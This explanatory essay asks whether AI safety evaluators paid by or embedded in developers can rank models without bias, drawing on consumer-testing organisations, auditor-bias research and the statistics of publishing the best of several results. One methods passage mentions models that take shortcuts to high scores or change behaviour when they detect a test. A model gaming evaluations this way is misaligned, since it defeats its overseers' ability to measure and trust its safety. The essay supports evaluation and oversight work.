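# Can an evaluator paid by or working inside an AI developer compare models' safety without bias? The evidence from consumer testing and from AI

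## Comparative testing, AI safety evaluation and the meaning of independence

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. A buyer or regulator who wants to know which of several models is safest needs a comparative test, which measures competing products by the same method. Consumer organisations have run comparative tests of household goods since the 1930s, and they hold that the tester must be independent of the companies that make, supply and market those goods. Many AI evaluators have much closer ties to the companies whose models they test. Can an evaluator who is paid by a developer, or works inside one, compare models' safety without bias?

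The question became practical in September 2026, when leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, as the evaluator Apollo Research noted in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the terms weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

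### The consumer-testing principle

The common wording of the principle comes from an encyclopedia article on product testing. According to the article, a comparative test programme's objectivity depends mainly on how independently its researchers can work from the products' manufacturers, suppliers and marketers. Independence in this sense is a matter of degree, and it applies to every maker in the comparison. An encyclopedia has no authority to set rules for testers, so the wording needs checking against the nearest thing to an official text, *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (ISO/IEC Guide 46, 2017). ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have since confirmed the 2017 edition.

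Guide 46 defines comparative testing broadly, as the "process of measuring the properties or performance of products". According to its annex, the purpose is to tell readers about the advantages and disadvantages of products, often by ranking them from best to worst. Crash-test programmes for new cars are one example. The guide explicitly excludes conformity assessment, which checks one product against a fixed requirement. The annex similarly distinguishes comparative testing from market surveillance, in which officials check whether products pass or fail a standard or a law.

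Several of the guide's rules protect the comparison itself:

- Samples should be the same as those that consumers can buy or will be able to buy. Testers should pick them at random and take care that no "special samples" get in.
- One laboratory generally tests all the products. A comparative method has to be repeatable enough to give a consistent ranking, but another laboratory may not be able to reproduce its exact figures.
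- The maker sees the results along with the list of characteristics and methods. A maker who disagrees should promptly supply data showing that the results are wrong or exceptional, or that the methods were unsuitable.

That last rule gives makers a chance to object but no power to approve or block a report. The guide's clauses on sampling, methods and presentation do not say who may pay the tester, so the guide supports the encyclopedia's principle only on the sample and the method. Consumer organisations' own purchasing rules go further on payment.

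Much outside safety testing of AI is closer to conformity assessment than to comparative testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop the most capable models, describes a two-stage process. Assessors first check whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it does, whether the developer's safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders may confirm the developer's tests, try different methods or add expertise the developer lacks. Even when done well, this work may not show a customer which of two models is safer.

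### How an AI safety evaluation works

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, set out good practice for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves aside attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, but these have the same basic parts as the tests it covers.

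The evaluator first decides exactly what to measure, for example how often a chatbot gives usable help to someone planning a fraud. The evaluator then chooses which model to test and how to run it, since the same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it, how much reasoning effort the evaluator allows, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. Next, the evaluator assembles a set of prompts or tasks. Keeping these private helps, because a model trained on them may score higher than it would on new ones.

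The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators rewrite instructions and adjust settings until the test draws out the level of ability they want to measure. They do this because a model that is able to do a task may still fail it if the prompt is confusing or the model refuses. The network recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for the final score can end up measuring how well the prompts fit those tasks. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

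Finally, the evaluator runs each task, preferably several times, since a model's answers vary even at the settings meant to make them most predictable. A computer program, a person or another language model with a marking scheme scores each answer. If a language model scores the answers, the evaluator should check a sample of its marks against human judgement. The evaluator should also read transcripts, because models sometimes find a shortcut to a high score, and some change their behaviour when they detect signs of a test.

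The result is often a failure rate. If an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, once each, and it gives harmful help in 40 cases, the failure rate is 4%. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 0.6 percentage points. In tests of dangerous ability, such as a simulated cyberattack, the model's success is the cause for concern.

Comparing two models fairly also requires giving each the same method, effort and access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between how evaluators score answers and how they obtain them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ when evaluators want to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. Fairness then depends on equal effort, which is harder to check than identical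 wording. An evaluator who spends three weeks on one model and an afternoon on another will probably find more dangerous behaviour in the first, even if it is no more dangerous. Unequal access can distort a comparison in the same way, for instance if one developer lets the evaluator switch off safeguards and the other does not.

These problems get worse when different evaluators test different models. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards, assessors design their studies inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. Consumer testers avoid most of this trouble because they usually use one laboratory.

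### Bias and random error

Bias, in a comparison, is the expected reported difference between two products minus the true difference. If T_A and T_B are the true failure rates of models A and B, and R_A and R_B are the rates that the evaluator reports, then

bias = E[R_A − R_B] − (T_A − T_B)

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, from choosing the tasks to deciding what to publish. Random error is the amount by which any single result misses that average. It comes from the luck of which tasks the evaluator drew and how the model happened to answer, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Bias does not shrink.

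Two hypothetical models would each give harmful help to a determined user in 4% of cases. The evaluator works harder on model A and finds 80% of its failures, but only 50% of model B's. On average, the evaluator will report 3.2% for A and 2% for B, a difference of 1.2 percentage points when the true difference is zero. With 1,000 requests per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so a careful reader might still attribute the gap to chance. With 100,000 requests per model, the standard error falls to about 0.07 points, which would make readers more confident in the false difference.

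An error that affects both models equally does less harm to a comparison. If the evaluator found only half of each model's failures, two models with true failure rates of 4% would both score 2%, and the comparison would be right. If the true rates were 6% and 4%, the reported rates would be 3% and 2%, so the gap would be too small but the ranking would be correct. The same error could make a pass-or-fail result wrong. Under a limit of 3%, two models with true rates of 4% would both pass. Conformity assessment therefore needs a test that measures the failure rate itself accurately, whereas a ranking can still be correct if the test misses the same share of every model's failures.

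The definition works only once people agree on what the true difference refers to. Guide 46's rule on samples is important here. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. These evaluations can reveal a danger before release, but a checkpoint may not behave like the version customers use. If the evaluator compares a checkpoint with a rival's finished product, the result can mislead customers even if every measurement is accurate.

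### Financial, operational and editorial independence

Financial independence is freedom from the tested company's money. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions allow a flat fee, but an evaluator paid that way may still worry about the next contract. The letter also calls for funding arrangements that would give evaluators confidence that they will stay funded after reaching unflattering conclusions. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

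Operational independence means that the developer does not control which version of the model the evaluator tests, which methods it uses, which staff it interviews or how much time it has. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that auditors should define their own measures and criteria, not just validate ones the company has picked. They found that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information, usually through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Wide access makes this kind of independence harder to judge, because an evaluator inside the company can examine far more than an outsider, but only for as long as the company allows it.

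Editorial independence concerns what the evaluator may publish. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow developers to redact reports only within a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under looser terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot fully check the basis for METR's conclusions. Comparing two companies would be harder still if each had removed different evidence.

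An evaluator can have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a laboratory may take a developer's fee but keep complete control of its method and report. An unpaid researcher may accept early access to a model on condition that the developer reviews the results before publication.

### Relations between evaluator and developer

The table below runs roughly from the evaluators who depend most on the tested developer to those who depend least.

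| Evaluator | Source of money | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer's payroll | Method, access and publication |
| Commissioned firm | Developer's fee | Whatever the contract reserves to it |
| Embedded evaluator on the developer's money | Developer's fee | Access to systems and staff, often redaction |
| Embedded evaluator on other money | Donors, government or a pooled fund | Access to systems and staff, often redaction |
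| Outside evaluator with in-kind support | Its own funds, plus free use, credits or early access | The support and any conditions on it |
| Government institute with an agreement | Taxpayers | Access beyond the public product |
| Outsider using the public product | Its own funds | The public version and its terms of use |
| Rival developer | Its own funds | The public version, or more by agreement |

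Real arrangements often mix these. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that it had given the American and British government institutes early access to versions of its o3 model. It also said it had sometimes paid private consultants, and that payment did not depend on what they found. An evaluator's place in the table can therefore change between projects, even with the same developer.

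The order is least certain in the middle, because an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still be limited in what it can examine. Replacing the developer's funding of an embedded evaluator with a donor's removes one source of pressure, but the developer still decides what the evaluator can see. Some embedded evaluators have secured the right to tell the public about such limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's agreement to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, gives Apollo that right. Taxpayers fund a government institute, but it may still need the developer's consent to test a model before release.

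Outsiders who use public products have the fewest ties to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and products. They consider this work valuable but insufficient, partly because outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Rival developers come last in the table only because it measures dependence on the company under test. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and neither needed the other's money to do it. But each sells a product that competes with the one it was testing, and under the consumer-testing principle a tester should be independent of all the manufacturers in a comparison. Anthropic said, in comments quoted by VentureBeat, that designing such test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A rival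 has a commercial reason to use that freedom in favour of its own model, even if nobody on its testing team intends to.

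## How consumer testers keep makers out of the test

ISO/IEC Guide 46 does not specify who may pay for a comparative test. Organisations that test products for the public have their own rules on this, which are similar across countries. In the United States, striking employees fired by an older testing organisation joined journalists, engineers and academics to found Consumers Union, now Consumer Reports, in 1936. In Britain, the Consumers' Association, a charity, launched *Which?* magazine in 1957 and now uses that name for most of its work. The West German government set up Stiftung Warentest, also a large tester, as a foundation in 1964. All three belong to International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a consortium of more than 40 consumer organisations that run joint tests. Its members accept no advertising and stay independent of industry and political parties.

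### Anonymous purchase

The basic safeguard is to buy the product in a shop without telling the maker. According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, staff and "secret shoppers" pay the full retail price for everything that goes into the ratings, and the organisation accepts no samples for testing. Because paint and food can vary by region, shoppers buy them in several parts of the country. Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously in shops, and so does Consumer NZ, New Zealand's ICRT member, according to its *About our testing*.

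Buying this way guards against special samples. A maker who knows which washing machine is going to the laboratory can send the best one off the line, or adjust it first. Otherwise, the maker would have to improve every machine to get a better result, which would also benefit customers. Because the tester pays for the product, it owes the maker nothing and need not worry about whether the maker will send the next sample.

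The rule has some gaps. Maria Rerecich, who directed electronics testing at Consumer Reports, said in AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports* that the organisation sometimes borrows a product but never keeps one for free, and that its ratings come from units bought through ordinary retail channels. Which? buys "almost every product" it tests.

Buying products anonymously is also slow and expensive. A tester who buys what customers buy has to wait until the product is on sale, so they cannot warn anyone before then. Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million in a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or roughly $3,000 each. Consumer NZ, which is much smaller, tests as many products as it can afford and uses its existing data to predict scores for some of the rest.

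Buying a product anonymously does not prevent its maker from changing it after the sale. In May 2018, Consumer Reports said it could not recommend the Tesla Model 3 because the car took too long to stop. Within days Tesla sent out a software update, and Consumer Reports retested the brakes and recommended the car. Owners benefited from better brakes, but the second test measured a car that Tesla had altered in response to the first.

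### Advertising, test design and makers' comments

A magazine that sells advertising to appliance makers risks losing a customer when it publishes a bad review. Consumer Reports, Which? and Stiftung Warentest avoid this problem by taking no advertising from the companies they rate. Which? also refuses donations, gifts and favours from manufacturers and service providers. Consumer Reports once declined to renew a car dealership's bulk subscription because the sale might have looked improper.

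Makers don't choose which products the testers compare. Which? reviews about 4,000 products and services in a typical year, mostly top sellers and products with new features. At Consumer Reports, editorial, technical and research staff plan the tests using market data and members' suggestions. If makers could choose, each would want its best model compared with its rivals' weaker ones, on whatever its own model does well.

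The same staff decide what counts as good performance, using government and industry standards as well as tests they devise to imitate ordinary use. To find out how well products last, Consumer Reports invites roughly 3 million members a year to answer surveys about products they own, and combines their answers on reliability and satisfaction with the laboratory results. A maker would find it hard to influence that many owners.

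These decisions are not neutral even when makers have no part in them. Score, a Swedish research centre with a project on the history of product testing, points out that choices about what to test, which criteria to use and how to rank the results depend on value judgments and are open to dispute. Two testers with no ties to industry might rank the same vacuum cleaners differently because one cares more about noise and the other about suction. Excluding makers ensures only that the person making the choice has nothing to gain from a particular maker's success.

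When Stiftung Warentest plans a test, it consults an advisory board of outside specialists, some of them from industry, and then makes the decision itself. Before publication, it sends each maker the measurements for that maker's own product but not the ratings, so the maker can point out factual mistakes but has no score to dispute. In some cases, Consumer Reports also lets manufacturers respond to criticism before publication.

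Such contact protects against the tester's errors and sometimes confirms that the tester was right. In 2010, Consumer Reports rated the Lexus GX 460 SUV unsafe after it failed an emergency handling test. Toyota, which makes Lexus, suspended sales, ran its own test, acknowledged the problem and issued a recall. In 2016, Consumer Reports found very inconsistent battery life in Apple's new MacBook Pro, which led to the discovery of a bug in Apple's web browser. In both cases, the maker knew things about the product that the tester did not, and the tester could use that knowledge without giving up control of the rating.

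### Limits on using results in advertising

A maker can also misrepresent a fair test's results after publication, for example by quoting the only favorable sentence in a mixed review. Under Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy*, companies may not use its ratings in advertising without written permission, condense its articles so that they lose their meaning, or falsely imply an endorsement. New York law also prohibits commercial use of a nonprofit tester's name or published results without written consent.

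If a ban on advertising ratings has no exceptions, it also keeps the tester from profiting from good ratings, because no maker can buy the right to advertise them. Consumer Reports gave up this protection in stages. The *No Commercial Use Policy* of Consumerist, a blog that Consumer Reports owned from 2008 to 2017, stated the ban without the words about written permission that appear in the present version.

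According to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024), the change began around 2016, when Consumer Reports started letting brands pay to reproduce whole articles and ratings charts on their websites. It tried out licences for advertising in 2020 and introduced them fully in 2021. A brand whose product scores high enough can now pay to show a "CR Recommended" mark. The brand's advertisements must carry a code that links to a short review listing what the testers liked and disliked about the product.

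This condition deals fairly well with selective quotation. A marketing director at the appliance maker LG told Retail Brew that having to show the flaws was "definitely a harder sell for leadership", but LG has bought licences for several years. In 2024, its website promoted 29 recommended appliances and included a chart in which LG made nine of the ten highest-rated front-loading washing machines. More than half of the participating brands have renewed each year.

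Which? and Stiftung Warentest sell similar licences. A brand that earns a Which? "Best Buy" can pay to put the logo on its packaging. In the 2023/24 financial year, 204 brands bought Which? endorsements. Stiftung Warentest has charged makers for using its test seal since 2013.

### Who pays the testers

Readers still pay for most of Consumer Reports' testing. Consumer Reports' *Financials* reports revenue and support of $244.4 million for the year to May 2025, including $208.3 million from subscriptions and other sales and $32.5 million from contributions. Members provide about 70% of revenue, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. The rest comes from donations, brand licences and a small amount of affiliate income, the fees a publisher earns when readers follow its links and buy something.

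The 2025 summary does not list money from sellers separately, but Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements* (2023) nearly do. In the year to May 2023, "other revenue" was $21.5 million, about 10% of the $213.4 million in sales. This was mainly referral fees, together with licences for articles, test data and the CR Recommended mark. Consumer Reports' *Form 990*, a tax return covering the following year, lists $4.2 million from Data Intelligence, a service that sells test and survey data to manufacturers, regulators and researchers.

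If shops pay the same referral fee on every brand, the tester has no reason to prefer one brand over another, so Consumer Reports may be right that such fees don't reward it for recommending a particular product. But a tester still earns more when readers buy something than when they learn that nothing in the category is worth having, and if the fee is a percentage of the price, it earns more on expensive products.

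A licence fee ties the tester more closely to the maker, because the maker pays it. Makers can buy a licence only after their product has done well, so they aren't paying for a rating that is still undecided. However, testers rate new models every year, and a tester that recommends more products has more licences to sell. Consumer Reports leaves the selling to an outside firm, the YGS Group, and Stiftung Warentest also uses an outside body to manage its seal. This separates the salespeople from the engineers, but the testing organisation still receives the income.

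Which? depends more on this kind of income. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers’ Association* (2025) gives total income of £83.7 million for 2024/25, including £21 million from sources other than subscriptions, up from £18 million a year earlier. These sources, which include commercial partnerships and fees for using its endorsements, provided about a quarter of its income. The charity receives no government funding.

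The trend may matter more than the current shares. Which? used growth in other income to offset a fall in subscriptions, while consumers were increasingly turning to AI to find reviews. Consumer Reports had about 4.6 million members in May 2025, roughly 5% fewer than a year before, and visits to its website have fallen by double digits over 18 months, as What's New in Publishing reported. If readers keep leaving, testers will have to cut back on testing or find other funding, and the companies they rate are among the few with an obvious reason to pay.

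Stiftung Warentest relies mainly on sales of its magazines and online articles, but the German government also pays it a subsidy to compensate for the advertising it gives up. ICRT's members share the cost of joint tests, and the European Commission funded an early comparative-testing project, which ended in 1991. Public money replaces a tie to makers with one to the government, which would become a problem if the tester had to rate a public service or a state-owned company.

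Donors can have an interest in the results too. In 2021, the Climate Imperative Foundation, an environmental group, gave Consumer Reports $375,000 to study gas stoves and indoor air quality. Consumer Reports disclosed the grant in a note with its October 2022 article on the health risks of gas stoves. The foundation does not sell stoves, so the grant did not break the rule against makers' money. But a reader could reasonably ask whether the foundation would have paid for another study if this one had found no risk.

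### When independent testers were wrong

Consumer Reports' independence from makers did not prevent a serious mistake in its tests of infant car seats. Its February 2007 issue reported that only two of 12 seats passed its side-impact tests, which it described as simulating a collision at 38.5 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, then tested the seats under conditions that matched that speed, and all of them passed. The outside laboratory that ran the tests for Consumer Reports had simulated a collision at 70 miles per hour. Consumer Reports withdrew the article on 18 January and sent its subscribers a postcard to apologise.

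Elementary mechanics suggests how such a mix-up can happen. Suppose that a vehicle of mass m₁, travelling at speed v, hits a stationary car of mass m₂ and the two move off together. Their total momentum stays the same, so the speed of the struck car jumps from zero to

v × m₁/(m₁ + m₂)

If the masses are equal, this is half of v. A laboratory sled that changes a child seat's speed by 38.5 mph therefore simulates a crash in which the striking vehicle was travelling at about 77 mph, or about 70 mph if it was a fifth heavier than the struck car. Setting the sled to the striking vehicle's speed would produce a much more violent crash than intended.

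The test was too severe for every seat, which mostly affected the pass-or-fail verdicts. The two seats that passed may still have been stronger than the others, but parents read that ten seats had failed at a speed where the regulator said they worked.

For most of its history, Consumer Reports had limited its contact with government and industry experts to protect its judgement. If anything, it had kept too much distance, since someone who ran side-impact tests for a living might have noticed that the results looked odd. Later in 2007 it began to take advice from a wide range of outside experts on how to design tests, while still making the final assessments itself. Stiftung Warentest uses its advisory boards in a similar way.

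Consumer Reports has also made more ordinary mistakes. In 1998, it retracted a claim that Iams dog food was nutritionally deficient, because it had made a systematic error in measuring potassium, calcium and magnesium. In 2006, it reported that six hybrid cars would probably not save their owners money. It then discovered that it had miscalculated depreciation, and that four of the six would save buyers money if they kept the cars for five years and received a federal tax credit.

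The dispute over the Suzuki Samurai was about the design of the test. In 1988, Consumers Union announced that this small off-road vehicle had shown a tendency to roll over and rated it "not acceptable". Suzuki sued in 1996, after Consumers Union mentioned the Samurai again in an anniversary issue. Suzuki used footage of the test runs and testimony from a former Consumers Union employee to argue that the testers had changed the course after the Samurai completed the usual one without tipping. Consumers Union defended its test. In 2002 a divided federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the case, but the two sides settled in July 2004 before one did. The settlement included no payment or retraction, and Consumers Union agreed to stop referring to the 1988 results in its advertising and promotional material.

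The settlement did not resolve whether the test was fair. Testers can have good reason to devise a new manoeuvre when they suspect a danger that the usual course doesn't reveal. But if they look for a failure in one vehicle and not in its competitors, the comparison is biased against that vehicle, even though no maker has paid for anything. Testers can want a striking result for their own reasons, including publicity and a sincere belief that the product is dangerous.

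Bose, which makes loudspeakers, sued over a phrase in a 1970 review, which said that the sound of instruments through its speakers tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, that the engineer responsible for the review knew this, and that Bose should receive damages. An appeals court overturned the decision, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed. Under American law Bose had to show "actual malice", meaning that the reviewers knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and the evidence did not show that.

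The ruling protected the tester from liability for an imprecise description but did not establish that the description was accurate. No company has won a final judgment against Consumer Reports, but that record reflects the protection American law gives to honest mistakes more than the number of mistakes made. Going to court is also expensive for the tester, even when it wins. The retailer Sharper Image sued over reviews of its air purifier, and Consumer Reports had to defend the case before a court dismissed it in 2004 and awarded Consumer Reports $525,000 for legal fees and costs.

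German courts also give testers wide discretion, provided that a published test is neutral, competent and honestly aimed at accuracy. The Federal Court of Justice set those limits in a 1975 case about ski bindings. Stiftung Warentest exceeded them in its dispute with the chocolate maker Ritter Sport. In late 2013 the foundation gave Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate its lowest grade. The laboratory had found piperonal, which tastes somewhat like vanilla, and the foundation concluded that a chemical process had produced it. That would have made the label's claim of "natural flavouring" misleading.

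Ritter Sport denied this and obtained an injunction, which a Munich court upheld in January 2014. A higher court rejected the foundation's appeal that September. The chocolate did contain piperonal, but finding it did not show how it was made. The foundation had inferred that from what it knew about industrial production. Ritter Sport's flavouring supplier had direct knowledge of the process and vouched that the flavouring was natural. A tester who buys a product in a shop and analyses it may therefore still lack the information needed to judge a claim about how it was made.

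### How far the record goes

The known errors are probably not a representative sample of all errors. The car seat, Samurai and Ritter Sport disputes became public because a regulator or a maker had the means to challenge the result, and Bose was willing to spend 13 years in court. In all four cases the tester had judged the product harshly. A maker whose product gets a flattering score by mistake has no reason to complain, and its rivals may not know enough to complain either. Independence should make errors in makers' favour rarer, but those errors are also the hardest to find in this record.

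There is also no suitable comparison group. To measure how much independence reduces bias, researchers would need to assign similar products at random to independent testers and to testers paid by the makers, and compare both sets of results with the products' true performance. Consumer organisations have never worked that way, and Score found research on testing laboratories "surprisingly scarce". The organisations' history shows that testers can buy products anonymously and keep makers out of the ratings for decades, on a budget that comes mostly from readers, and still get crash speeds and chemistry wrong. That history does not show how much more often, or in which direction, the same testers would have erred if the makers had been paying.

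## How a test can be biased when every measurement is honest

A sponsored comparison can favour its sponsor even if nobody falsifies a number. The sponsor may be able to influence who is hired, what they test, how hard they look for failures and which results are published.

### Leniency and noise

Let a model's score be the percentage of harmful requests that it handles safely, so that a model with a 10% failure rate scores 90. The reported score of model A is then

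R_A = T_A + L_A + e_A

where T_A is the true score and e_A is noise, which averages zero. L_A is leniency, the amount by which the whole procedure overstates A's score on average. Subtracting the same equation for model B gives

R_A − R_B = (T_A − T_B) + (L_A − L_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The bias in the comparison is therefore L_A − L_B.

An error that both models share, such as equal leniency, doesn't change their ranking, but it can let an unsafe model pass a fixed standard. Leniency towards only one sponsor distorts both the ranking and the comparison with the standard. Suppose the true scores are 90 for model A and 92 for model B, but the evaluator is 4 points too lenient towards A because A's developer is paying. The reported scores will then average 94 and 92, which wrongly ranks A above B and overstates how safe A is.

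An evaluator who takes the same fee from every developer might therefore rank their models correctly while overstating the safety of all of them. But even with equal fees, the evaluator may be more lenient with some developers than others. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to default and are paid by those borrowers. In the model, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for a borrower who brings it a lot of business. A developer who commissions ten evaluations a year could likewise matter more to an evaluator than one who commissions a single evaluation.

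### Choosing the evaluator and the test

Honest evaluators differ in how strict they are. One laboratory's methods might usually give scores that are 2 points too low, another's might give accurate scores, and a third's might give scores that are 2 points too high. A developer who knows this can hire the third laboratory, which will test the developer's models exactly as it would test anyone else's.

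If that laboratory tests both models, its general leniency doesn't affect how they rank. The developer gains an advantage over its rival only if the laboratory's methods happen to suit the developer's model, or if a stricter laboratory tested the rival's model.

Financial auditing has a similar problem, because companies choose their own auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, noted that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one. They acknowledged that there is only indirect evidence that this lowers audit quality.

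A sponsor can also choose a test that suits its model. Suppose model A gives harmful help with 4% of hacking requests and 12% of fraud requests, and model B with 10% and 6%. On a test split equally between the two subjects, both models fail 8% of the time. If three-quarters of the prompts are about hacking, A fails 6% of the time and B fails 9%. Both figures are accurate, and A's sponsor could defend the emphasis on hacking by saying that hacking is a higher priority.

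The choice of which version of a competitor's model to test can also bias a comparison. A developer might compare its new model with a rival's model from last year, or with a current one running without its usual safeguards. ISO/IEC Guide 46's rule that samples should match what consumers can buy would exclude a version without the safeguards that customers get, but it might not exclude last year's model, which could still be on sale.

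Whoever designs a test also decides how much detail the public gets. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) reaches a similar result for a certifier with no competitors. In a range of settings, such a certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Buyers then learn that a product met the standard, but not which of two certified products is better.

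### Effort and judgement during the test

An evaluator who searches harder for one model's failures will find more of them. In a safety test, a sponsor therefore benefits if the evaluator does less work on the sponsor's model or more on a rival's. In a test of useful abilities, the sponsor gains by sending engineers to help the evaluator get the best results from the sponsor's model, but the same help in a safety test may expose more failures.

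Even careful checking can introduce bias. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 40 of 400 prompts. The program that scores the answers misses eight of these failures and wrongly marks eight safe answers as failures, so it still reports 40 failures, or 10%. The evaluator, surprised that the sponsor's model did so badly, rereads the 40 answers marked as failures and removes the eight mistakes, which lowers the reported rate to 8%. Every correction was right, but the evaluator never looked for the eight failures the program missed.

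In a review of psychological research, Moore and colleagues reported that people with a stake in a conclusion focus on evidence that supports it and examine conflicting evidence more critically. People often do this without noticing. Moore and colleagues argued that this unconscious bias is far more common among auditors than deliberate corruption.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). Those working for the company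 also gave more favourable estimates of the correct figures, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The cases were hypothetical, so pressure from a real client could have a larger effect. The participants were also probably more cautious than usual, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

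In two further experiments, members of the public acted as buyers and sellers of a company or as their agents. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the researchers, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

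Some agents in that experiment received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped for further business from the client. The type of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too. This suggests that a fixed fee, which the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow, may not be enough to keep an evaluator neutral. However, the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. The agents also started out as advocates for one side, which a safety evaluator is not supposed to be.

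Moore and colleagues had earlier proposed that small biases can grow through what they called "moral seduction". An auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting the earlier decision was questionable. After several years, the auditor may be helping to hide a clear violation. An AI evaluator who had approved a model using a weak test would have a similar reason to accept the same test for the next model.

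### Publishing the best of several results

A sponsor who cannot influence the evaluator can still choose among the results. Suppose two models both fail 10% of the time, and an evaluator sends each the same 400 prompts. Each measured failure rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.1 points. On average, the measured difference is zero.

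Suppose the sponsor of model A commissions five independent suites and publishes only the one in which A does best against B. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so A will look about 2.5 points safer than B even though the two are equally safe.

The sponsor may also get a statistically significant win. At the one-sided 2.5% level, that requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.2 points. Each suite has a 2.5% chance of producing such a lead by luck, so the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. This chance rises with the number of suites.

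| Independent suites run | A's average lead in the best one | Chance of at least one "significant" win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 4.9% |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 11.9% |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 22.4% |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 39.7% |

The sponsor gets a smaller advantage by repeating only its own model's test. If it publishes the best of five results for A next to a single result for B, A will look about 1.7 points safer on average.

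In all these cases, selecting among noisy results makes the evaluation more lenient. If the sponsor published all five suites, readers would have an unbiased comparison based on 2,000 prompts per model, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the sponsor published only the best suite but disclosed that it had run five, readers could still allow for luck by requiring significance at the 0.5% level instead of 2.5%, which would bring the chance of a false win back to about 2.5%.

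Bias normally stays the same as a test gets larger, but the bias in this example shrinks because the results of larger suites vary less by chance. With 40,000 prompts per suite, the best of five would favour A by only about a quarter of a point. Larger suites help much less when they cover different harms. If A's true lead over B varies across suites with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five suites favours A by about 4.3 points with 400 prompts per suite, and still by 3.5 points with unlimited prompts.

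*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in its simulation of the market for AI models. A developer's published score on each benchmark is the highest it has achieved so far, so luck can raise it but not lower it. The rule is meant to imitate how developers report scores in public, but it is an assumption and does not show how often they do this. A leaderboard that lets developers test private variants does give them the opportunity.

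### Shopping for ratings

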